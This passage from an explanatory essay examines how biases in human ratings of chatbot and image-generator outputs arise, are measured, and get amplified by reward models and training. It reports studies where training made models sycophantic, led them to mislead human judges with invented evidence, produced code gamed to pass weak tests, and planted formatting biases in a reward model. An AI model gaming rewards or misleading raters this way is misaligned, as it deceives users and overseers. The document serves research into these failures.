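| Simulated outcome | Moderate, mostly for building the simulation | Low | Fresh | Clear, but only as accurate as the simulation |
| Return visits | Low | Leavers give no reason | Not needed | Very difficult |

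Dropout can reverse a comparison between two answers. Suppose that 1,000 people follow each of the two backup answers, and that the backup works for 900 people with A and 800 with B. Half of the people whose backups work reply to a survey. Among those whose backups fail, half reply with A but only a tenth with B, because most of the B group quit the chatbot in anger. The survey then shows a success rate of 90% for A (450 of 500) and 95% for B (400 of 420). These numbers are invented, but the risk exists whenever the people with the worst experience are the hardest to reach. Paying a random sample of users to stay in touch would reduce this risk, and the developer should report how many people from each group did not reply.

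Memory can distort even honest replies. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which kidney transplant patients predicted that their quality of life would rise by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. After the operation, they reported a rise of 15. They also remembered their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had rated it at the time, which would make the transplant look more beneficial than it was. A chatbot user may similarly remember their files as more disorganized than they were before the chatbot helped. Developers can avoid relying on memory by recording the starting point and showing the user the chatbot's original answer again.

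People also come to accept bad outcomes. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with choices they cannot reverse, because they work harder to justify them. A user who has wiped the old laptop may therefore rate the advice more generously than one who can still start again. If the developer first asked what happened and then asked for an opinion, they would at least have a fact to compare with the rating.

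Counting return visits doesn't rely on surveys or on people's memories, but the counts are hard to interpret. Someone whose backup works may have no reason to come back, while someone whose backup keeps failing may return every day. In a post, OpenAI acknowledges that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. People also return out of habit, because they have already paid for a subscription, or because they have become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, a problem OpenAI mentions in the same post. Return visits also serve the company's commercial interest, so they need to be checked against a measure that doesn't.

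Waiting is especially inefficient when the important event is rare. If 5% of laptops fail in a year, a developer has to follow 2,000 users of each answer to see about 100 backups tested by a failure. The other 1,900 can say whether the instructions were pleasant to follow, but not whether the backup works. By the end of the year, the developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote the answers.

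Raters can often learn the consequences sooner. The developer could ask 100 users of each answer to restore a folder from their backup on the day they make it, then rate the answer. This would reveal most corrupt copies within an hour, without a simulator or a year's wait, although it would miss a disk that fails later. For a short poem, whose main consequence is the pleasure of reading it, an immediate rating is usually enough.

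## Measuring the bias in ratings already collected

Many developers already have a large number of ratings and can't ask the same raters a better question, but they can still estimate how much weight those raters gave to a feature such as length. The cheaper of two methods is a regression that compares answers to the same prompt. The other is an edited-pair experiment, in which the developer changes one feature of an answer, keeps the substance the same, and asks new raters to choose between the two versions.

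### Twelve features of chatbot replies

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied regression to PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. In late 2023, 1,396 people each held up to seven conversations. They wrote an opening prompt, read replies from up to four of 21 models, and gave each reply a score from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues related 29,347 of these scores to twelve features that a program could measure in the text. In simplified form, their equation was

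score = conversation + β₁ × feature₁ + ... + β₁₂ × feature₁₂ + model + position + error

The conversation term is a separate constant for each conversation. It accounts for everything the competing replies have in common, such as a hard prompt or a generous rater, so the β weights reflect only differences between replies to the same prompt. The model term accounts for each model's average quality, and the position term accounts for where the reply appeared on the screen. Each β is how many points the score changes when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

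| Feature | Change in score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | -2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, and the figure for caution markers was near zero. But the program only counted phrases such as "be careful" and "consult a professional", and the count had almost no relation to how safe participants thought a reply was. Raters may value good warnings, such as advice to test a backup, in ways this measure misses.

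The weights are modest compared with the spread of the scores. In a typical conversation, the best and worst replies were 52 points apart, about nine times the weight on length. The model and position terms alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding seven features that Chen and colleagues designed to represent qualities such as factuality and helpfulness raised this to 22.6%. Adding five others instead (length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals) raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The remaining three-quarters of the variation may reflect substance that word counts can't capture, personal taste, or inconsistency. These figures don't support the idea that people rate mostly by appearance.

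In later turns, participants compared two replies from the same model, and the weight on length fell to 1.84 points. The weights from the opening turn correctly predicted the preferred reply in only 54.8% of these pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

PRISM is also a poor guide to long answers. Its replies had a median length of 57 words because the original study told the models to stay under 50, as *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. About 13% stopped mid-sentence when they reached an output limit. A "longer" reply might therefore have 80 words where its rival had 50, and the extra 30 could easily be worth reading. The same may not be true of the extra 300 when a reply of 800 words is compared with one of 500.

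In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of the PRISM participants back to compare four versions of Meta's Llama models. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. If four replies were otherwise equal and one was 100 characters longer, people would choose the longer one 34% of the time instead of 25%. The researchers also used a language model to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. With length held constant, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher out of 100 for each additional point of specificity (concrete advice as opposed to platitudes), and 2.3 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy.

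### Comparing ratings with what people said they wanted

PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before they saw any replies. If someone cares most about facts but rates longer replies higher, a developer might conclude that length distracted them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who considered a quality relatively important gave more weight to the text feature that represented it. On average, the weight rose by only 0.09 points, which could easily be due to chance.

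That result may be due more to the features than to the people. The program measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalized words, and this count had almost no relation to how factual participants judged a reply to be. Chen and colleagues then measured each quality by how other participants had judged the model that wrote the reply. With this measure, the average rise was 0.93 points, so people's priorities did show in their ratings, although the effect was small. The new measure also averaged many people's opinions and was probably less noisy, which would itself strengthen the link between priorities and ratings.

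Participants' written comments were a better predictor of how much weight they gave length than their stated priorities were. Participants who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The program that searched for these requests missed about four in five of them, so its counts understate how common they were.

People also differed in how much they liked longer replies. Relative to the spread of each person's own scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation across people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies when everything else is equal. Six conversations per person, the median in PRISM, are too few to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets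 of estimates correlated at only 0.02. A developer with this much data can estimate the average weight for a group but can't correct each rater individually.

### Style control on leaderboards

Arena's style control, the adjustment mentioned at the start, applies regression to votes. It adds one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

logit P = θ_A - θ_B + γ(x_A - x_B)

P is the chance that a voter prefers model A's answer, and logit P is the log odds, ln(P/(1 - P)). Each θ is a model's strength, x is the amount of a feature in its answer, and γ is the weight that voters give the feature. The analyst fits θ and γ together to the votes, then ranks the models by θ alone.

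LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024) with four features: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that it could compare the features' weights.

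| | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | - | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | - | - | - |

When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the weight on lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain lists, so the weight on lists included some of the effect of length. An unmeasured feature could inflate the weight on length in the same way.

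Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of votes, that A's answers are longer by one unit on the rescaled measure, and that γ is 0.25. The logarithm of A's odds of winning is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Style control subtracts 0.25, which leaves 0.155 and reduces A's win rate to 1/(1 + exp(-0.155)) ≈ 54%. On the usual Elo scale, one unit of length corresponds to about 43 points, more than the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026.

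The adjustment left the top model in the 2024 ranking in first place but moved others considerably. Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to eighteenth, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the analysis. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, while emojis, though eye-catching, had a weight of -0.004. Tone seemed to matter more in the unadjusted votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them, as Arena suggests in another copy of the post, and voted for the answer that did.

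Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, though the adjustment doesn't suit every task equally well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the company made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for search in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added terms for two more biases in a new batch of votes, in which voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes similar adjustments for length, formatting and loading time.

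The position term is easier to interpret than the length term. Unlike extra length, appearing on the left can't make an answer more useful, so if Arena assigns sides at random, the position term's whole weight is bias.

### Why an association is not yet a bias

In the earlier formula, r = v + (c + b)·s, a feature such as length earns a weight of c + b, where c is the real help it gives and b is the excess. A regression can also pick up a third quantity. Suppose that the substance of an answer, v, tends to improve by an amount d with each additional unit of length. An analyst who hasn't measured substance will then find

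γ = c + b + d

A γ of 0.25 could mean that voters overvalue length by 0.25. It could also mean that b is zero and longer answers are better by that amount. In that case, model A's 60% win rate was accurate, and style control should not have reduced it to 54%.

In the backup example, the advice to test the copy makes answer A longer. If a developer discounts length, A loses some of the credit for that advice. Length and quality can also share a cause. In LMSYS's example of a reasoning question, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. The model terms in the equation account for some models being better on average, but not for one model giving better answers to some prompts than to others.

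In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that length had more weight when the prompt was longer and when the topic was controversial. This hints that some of the extra length was useful, since long questions and contested topics often need fuller answers. However, answers to them are also harder to judge, and a rater who is unsure may treat length as a sign of quality. If weak answers instead tend to contain padding, d is negative and the regression will underestimate the bias.

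An analyst can reduce this problem by adding to the regression a measure of usefulness based on a standard chosen beforehand. If that measure captured the answer's overall usefulness perfectly, c and d would drop out, leaving b as the weight on length. Half of c + d would still look like bias if the measure captured only half of what longer answers add.

The measure of accuracy should not come from the raters themselves, because their overall impression of an answer can influence it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included some replies that a model had written for a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than the others. Crowdworkers still marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. If raters give lower accuracy marks to answers they dislike, those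 marks partly reflect their preferences, and controlling for the marks could hide a real bias.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Analysts can sometimes separate cases where a feature is useful from cases where it isn't. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Search Arena*, a study of votes on chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, which could be reasonable because citations let readers check claims. But when the researchers checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, they found that citations were associated with more votes even when the pages did not.

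This is stronger evidence of bias than a weight on length, because a citation that doesn't support its claim should add little to an answer's usefulness. But it is still only an association. An answer with many irrelevant citations may appeal to users for other reasons, and a cited page can interest them even if it doesn't support the claim. We also can't tell whether users never thought of checking the links, or had no time to open ten pages and took the links as a sign of careful work.

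### Changing one feature and keeping the substance

An edited-pair experiment removes d from the equation, because both versions of an answer have the same substance. The developer takes a real answer, say backup answer A, and makes a second version with its four steps in a table. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test confirms that both versions give the same advice. Raters then choose between the two versions, which appear side by side in random order. The developer repeats the test with many other answers. If a language model does the editing, it should also rewrite the plain version, since rewriting can improve an answer in ways unrelated to the table.

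If raters choose the version with the table 62% of the time, the log odds are 0.49, which is an estimate of c + b for tables. If a regression on ordinary ratings had given tables a weight of 0.8, about 0.31 of that weight would come from something that usually accompanies tables, such as fuller content. Separating c from b still requires testing the two versions in use.

Hosking and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type on assertiveness. They gave several 2023 models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. The models summarized news, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers looked for errors in the replies, another scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive each reply was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

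The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and they missed more of them in assertive replies than in cautious ones. By the researchers' count, the cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary replies, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Because the researchers checked accuracy separately, these results show that tone biased the crowdworkers' judgments, not just that people like a confident tone.

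The experiment did not hold substance fixed, though, because the models wrote a new reply for each instruction. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. Refusals made up 24% of the cautious replies and 3.5% of the ordinary ones, so Hosking and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks may not have been neutral. Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, but good replies may have sounded more confident. Current models make different and often subtler errors, so the size of the effect in 2023 is weak evidence of its size now.

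Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting experiment controlled the substance more closely, but its judges were language models, so it can't confirm the result for people.

Researchers can also plant flaws in answers and see whether raters notice them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowdworkers, experts and language models answers with deliberate faults. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Salience bias could explain this, since a grammatical mistake is easier to notice than a false date, but the raters may simply not have known the facts. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could plant errors that raters have the knowledge to catch, such as a sum that doesn't add up, and point half of the raters to the relevant line. If those raters marked the answer down and the others did not, inattention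 would be the more likely explanation.

### When ordinary text wins

Some evidence suggests that raters favour familiar text over text that stands out. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for this "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They compared answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and measured typicality by the probability a language model assigned to the wording. The more typical answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating.

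A preference for predictable wording is hard to reconcile with a general preference for striking answers. It may not be an error, because familiar phrasing is often easier to read, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Raters could still favor conspicuous layout, since headings and lists are so common in chatbot answers that they can be both typical and eye-catching.

A study of word choice suggests that one conspicuous word can count against a text. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback explains why chatbots overuse certain words. They compared a version of Llama from before training on feedback with the version released after it, and listed the words the later version used more. "Nuanced" increased the most, from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then had the later model write hundreds of versions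 of scientific abstracts, and chose 30 pairs of equal length in which one version had many of the listed words and the other had few. They excluded versions containing notorious words such as "delve".

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in lower-income countries. After removing those who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, they had 4,039 choices. People chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. But they chose it only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off.

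Both results are weaker than they look. Juzek and Ward describe the overall preference as highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs and each pair had more than 100 ratings. Their second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but it shows only that the average is above zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could produce.

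The comparison for "nuanced" was not planned and, judging from the percentages, rests on about eight pairs. The two versions in each pair also came from separate attempts at the same abstract, so they could differ in more than word choice. An experiment that changed only "nuanced" to "subtle" would test the explanation directly.

Even so, these findings are a reason to estimate a separate weight for each feature, since raters might overvalue length and penalize a word they associate with chatbots.

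Detecting a small effect also requires a lot of data. If every choice were independent, a developer would need about 1,700 of them for a 52.4% preference to be two standard errors above 50%. Collecting more ratings on the same 30 pairs helps only up to a point, because the result will still depend on the peculiarities of those pairs. For the same budget, ten ratings on each of 400 pairs would give a more reliable estimate than 133 ratings on each of 30.

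## What training does with a biased rating

A reward model can learn from its raters to overvalue features such as headings or length. This may barely affect any one comparison, but training favours the outputs that the reward model scores highest among many, which can turn a slight preference into an obvious change of style.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score, either to show to the user or to train on.

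### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose that in the earlier formula, r = u + b·s, usefulness u and salience s are jointly normal across the possible answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ. Each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive ρ means that more striking answers tend to be more useful, perhaps because careful answers are usually well laid out, and a negative ρ means that they tend to be less useful.

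The variance of the score is 1 + b² + 2bρ. Call its square root σ. The best of n scores is then mσ on average, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for n = 16). Only part of a high score reflects usefulness. For normal variables, an answer with score r has an expected usefulness of r times the covariance of u and r, divided by σ². That covariance is 1 + bρ. Putting mσ in place of r gives

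expected usefulness = m(1 + bρ)/√(1 + b² + 2bρ)

The same steps give the expected salience of the chosen answer, m(b + ρ)/√(1 + b² + 2bρ). An answer picked at random would average zero on both. For the best of 16, the results are:

| Excess weight b | Usefulness, ρ = 0 | Salience, ρ = 0 | Usefulness, ρ = -0.6 | Salience, ρ = -0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 | -1.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 0.35 | 1.74 | -0.79 |
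| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.53 | -0.22 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 | -0.22 | 1.53 |

A small bias changes the style of the answers much more than their usefulness. With b at 0.2 and no correlation, selection loses only 2% of the usefulness it could have gained, but the average chosen answer is more striking than about 64% of the answers the model would ordinarily write. Users could notice the change in style long before any test detected the loss of usefulness.

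A larger bias mostly reduces the benefit of choosing among several answers. With b at 1 and no correlation, choosing from 16 answers does about as much good as an unbiased choice from six, which is still much better than picking an answer at random.

Selection makes answers less useful than random choice only when bρ is below -1. Since ρ can't be lower than -1, b must be greater than 1, which means the excess weight on salience must exceed the weight on usefulness. Salience and usefulness must also be negatively correlated. At ρ = -0.6, for example, b has to exceed 1.67. Generating more answers doesn't change this threshold, because n affects only m, which multiplies the whole result. In the worst case in the table, choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 16 would lower usefulness from -0.22 to -0.40.

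Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning changes average usefulness and salience in the same ratio as best-of-n selection, and the threshold is the same. Developers usually reward high scores and penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where β is the strength of training. If u and s are jointly normal, this raises average usefulness by β(1 + bρ) and average salience by β(b + ρ).

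### What the bell curve hides

The normal assumption makes usefulness rise or fall in a straight line as the score increases. In practice, a second heading may help a reader, but a tenth may get in the way. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimizing an imperfect substitute for the real goal commonly improves performance on that goal at first and then worsens it. The formula cannot produce that reversal, because in it stronger selection only magnifies the initial gain or loss.

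The assumption also hides the effect of a few unusually high scores. Suppose half the answers to a prompt have a colourful table. The reward model ranks four-fifths of these below every plain answer and the remaining fifth above every plain answer, so on average a table lowers an answer's rank. If the developer picks the better of two answers, the share of chosen answers with a table falls from 50% to 35%. If the developer picks the best of 16, the share rises to 81%, because the 16 usually include at least one of the top-ranked answers with a table. A developer who tested the reward model only on pairs would wrongly expect picking the best of 16 to make tables rarer.

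*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves results that don't need the normal assumption. In its idealized version of reinforcement learning, a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(βr) among the original model's answers. The paper also shows that the change depends on how much the answers vary. If the model almost never writes a table, training has few tables to favour, although repeated rounds can make them more common each time.

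They tested the prediction on sycophancy, but the mathematics applies to any feature. They took questions in which the user expressed a false belief and, for each one, had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so the same reward model can encourage a fault on one prompt and discourage it on another. This was a real prediction, because the scored answers came from a different model than the one that produced the answers for selection.

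### Planting a preference for lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately biased a reward model and followed the effects through training. They took answer pairs rated by GPT-4 and removed every pair in which either answer contained a list or bold text. They then added a small number of pairs in which the answers differed only in that one had a list, and labelled the answer with the list the winner.

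They tested the reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in whether the answer had a list. When trained without the planted pairs, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when planted pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 examples, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. Biasing the model toward bold text took slightly more data, but at 0.7% the bold version scored higher 88% of the time.

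These percentages show how often the list version scored higher, not by how much, so we can't convert them into a value of b. The experiment also made the bias unusually easy to learn. The researchers had removed all other lists, so the reward model saw lists only in the planted pairs, and all of those pairs favored the list. Ordinary ratings favor lists in some pairs and not in others. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained models on feedback from a mixture of biased and unbiased users, and found that nearly 40% biased users was enough to make one small model substantially less honest. That study measured a different fault in a different way, but its result is a reason not to assume that 0.7% biased data would spoil any dataset.

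Zhang and colleagues next used a reward model with planted preferences for both bold text and lists to choose among answers from Llama-3-8B. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with each feature rose only modestly, from 42.8% to 51.9% for bold text and from 57.1% to 64.4% for lists.

Training had a larger effect on a version of the model that had rarely used bold text. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs that the reward model had labelled, either all at once or in three rounds with new answers each round. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

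| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 | 64.0 |

The style changed a lot, while the test scores moved by only a few points in either direction. This fits the calculation, in which a bias changes how answers look well before it does much damage. Repeated rounds had a stronger effect than a single round with the same number of prompts. After each round, the model was more likely to produce the favoured formatting, so the reward model had more of it to select in the next round.

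But the planted pairs may not explain the whole change. A similar model, trained by another team with more data and without the planted pairs, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. The mathematics and programming tests also leave out much of what users want from a chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2, a broader test in which GPT-4 compares answers, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10% to 33% over the three rounds of DPO. Some of that improvement may have come from formatting, because GPT-4 favoured bold text in 89.5% of the edited pairs, counting ties as half.

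### Approval and correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether this kind of training misleads people, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The team trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge whether the answers were correct and gave them three minutes per question.

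In one version, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. After training, readers approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers' approval of its answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. A programming experiment had a similar result.

The readers' main problem was that they couldn't check the answers properly in the time available, and eye-catching presentation explains little of the result. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. Its programs became harder to read, so the student judges relied on a few simple tests that the faulty programs could pass.

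In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that the reward model couldn't check the answers either, because it never saw the passages. The language model saw only about the first 500 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The trained model had learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

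In the formula's terms, this reward model could score how convincing an argument sounded, but not whether it was right. If the score depends only on s, the expected usefulness of the highest-scoring of n answers is mρ. When convincing arguments are no more likely than others to be correct, ρ is zero and selection does not improve expected usefulness. The actual result was close to this.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned little beyond guessing, so most of the gain came from access to the full passages. Their computing budget covered retraining for only one of the three original set-ups. They did not retrain the programming model, although about 30% of its problem descriptions had also been cut short, and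 they did not repeat the human study.

Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, another copy of the critique. They argued that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that real raters have no time to check long documents. The critics accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment is still a fair warning about rewarding answers that nobody can check, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

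*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds evidence for the same concern. It measured how closely a model's claims followed the facts available to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training for immediate user satisfaction reduced the figure from 0.575 to 0.269. The model still seemed to encode the facts but had become less likely to report them. As in the shopping experiment, false claims could earn approval without being vivid.

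### Image generators and saturated colours

Developers can train image generators with models such as HPS and PickScore, which predict the pictures people would prefer, and this can make the pictures literally more vivid. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, used HPS to train the generator Janus-Pro. Its pictures developed vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, and many became unrealistic and over-saturated. Its aesthetic scores rose, but it scored lower on including the requested objects in the right arrangement.

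*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a more severe failure in another generator. The HPS score kept rising, but after about 160 training steps the pictures became severely over-saturated. The paper attributes part of this to a common training algorithm, GRPO, which compares each picture with others made for the same prompt and rescales the differences between their scores. When the scores are almost equal, rescaling turns a trivial lead into a large one. For example, three pictures that score 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501 get the same rescaled scores as three that score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A tiny bonus for brighter colour can therefore influence training as strongly as a real difference in quality.

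Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that the faults in the pictures depend on the preference model. HPS leads to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. These differences complicate the conclusion that the people who rated the original pictures overvalued bright colours. If the faults came only from a shared human love of bright colour, we would expect the models to agree more.

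People also disliked the results. Shen and colleagues asked trained annotators to judge pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators for each. A method called DanceGRPO raised the HPS score of the generator FLUX.1-dev from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of pictures rated excellent fell from 8.2% to 5.3% for realism and from 5.3% to 3.7% overall. Another method, DRaFT, raised the HPS score almost as much without reducing realism. The researchers were comparing these methods with one of their own, so they had an interest in finding faults.

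One explanation is that raters slightly preferred the more colourful of two ordinary pictures, and the preference models learned that more colour was better. Training then produced pictures far more colourful than any the raters had compared. If so, the raters may have had little or no bias, and the failure came from applying their preferences to levels of colour where those preferences no longer held. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. A researcher could test it by showing people the same picture at many levels of saturation and checking whether the preference model's scores peak at the level people like best.

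A generator that makes garish pictures after training may still be better than it was before. On the WISE benchmark, training Janus-Pro with HPS raised its realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 and its aesthetic score from 0.38 to 0.61. The pictures that Hong's team criticized therefore came from a generator that had improved on average by these measures. This resembles the rows of the table in which bias reduces the benefit of selection without reversing it.

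Saturation is only one part of the recognizable "AI look". A blog post, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), quotes a report by the image company Krea on LAION Aesthetics, a program that developers often use to select training pictures. Krea found the program highly biased toward women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. The look may therefore begin with the choice of training pictures, before anyone trains the generator on preferences. Salience also doesn't easily explain the soft textures, which have less detail to draw the eye.

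Other drifts concern the subject of the picture. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator moved toward an anime style and sometimes added unrequested people. Its training reward and a separate preference score both rose at first, but the separate score later levelled off or fell, which the normal model cannot predict. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds a similar bias toward good-looking people, and cites an argument that preference models undervalue abstract art and unhappy expressions. This is a particular problem for users who ask for an ugly or sombre picture.

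Some developers have tried to correct the problem. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls over-saturated textures a known issue and describes a generator trained to avoid them. The company says people rated it about as highly as one of its closed models, which suggests that users can be satisfied without garish colours. In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* described a preference model trained on about 5 million Arena votes. Its developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures so that the model would rely on them less, and added a separate penalty for pictures that exploited the reward.

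### When automatic checks supply the reward

Being striking helps an answer less when a program checks the result. In the tax example, the answer with the wrong total fails regardless of its table's colour. If the check measured everything that mattered, b would be zero. Wen's team found some support for this. When they trained their models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

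Most checks cover only part of what users want, and preferences may still decide the rest. Suppose eight of 16 answers to a tax question have the right total. If the developer discards the others and then applies a biased reward model, the bias can select a needlessly decorated answer but not one with the wrong total. The protection is weaker if the developer instead adds the reward for a correct total to the preference reward. If a correct total earns 1 point, an answer with the wrong total still wins when its preference reward is 1.5 points higher.

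An incomplete check also causes its own distortions. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a reward based on objective correctness favours a fault, developers should treat this as a mistake in specifying the check, whereas a preference reward that favours the same fault may accurately reflect what raters chose. The programming experiment by Wen's team, for example, used an automatic check that required programs to pass only the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones.

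These distortions can also make pictures plainer. When Hong and colleagues replaced HPS with a program that detects whether the requested objects are present, the generator produced simpler scenes with the objects in the centre. The pictures matched their prompts better but were less varied. With either reward, the generator also produced misshapen and duplicated objects, because neither reward reliably penalized such errors.

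*TruthRL* (2025) found that rewarding only accuracy on factual questions made models slightly more accurate but much more likely to state falsehoods. If a correct answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average. The model therefore learns to guess, even if no rater sees the answer.

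## Correcting the reward model

Developers can correct a reward model without asking raters to redo their ratings, but they first need to know why it gives a feature, such as tables, too much weight. The raters may have overvalued tables, or the error may have arisen in training. A model trained on ordinary ratings can give tables weight that belongs to the better substance that tends to come with them (d in the earlier formula), so it can overvalue tables even if the raters did not.

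### Checking the model against people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave the same pairs of edited answers to people, four reward models and three LLM judges. The reward models were all trained on the same public dataset. The researchers studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most were online workers, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical.

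People chose the longer version in 34% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60%. For jargon, the figures were 21% and 48%. The reward models also favoured vague answers far more often than people did. In these cases, the models seem to have added a bias that people did not share. But people and reward models both chose lists about 90% of the time. If that is too often, the error is in people's ratings, and comparing the models with people can't reveal it.

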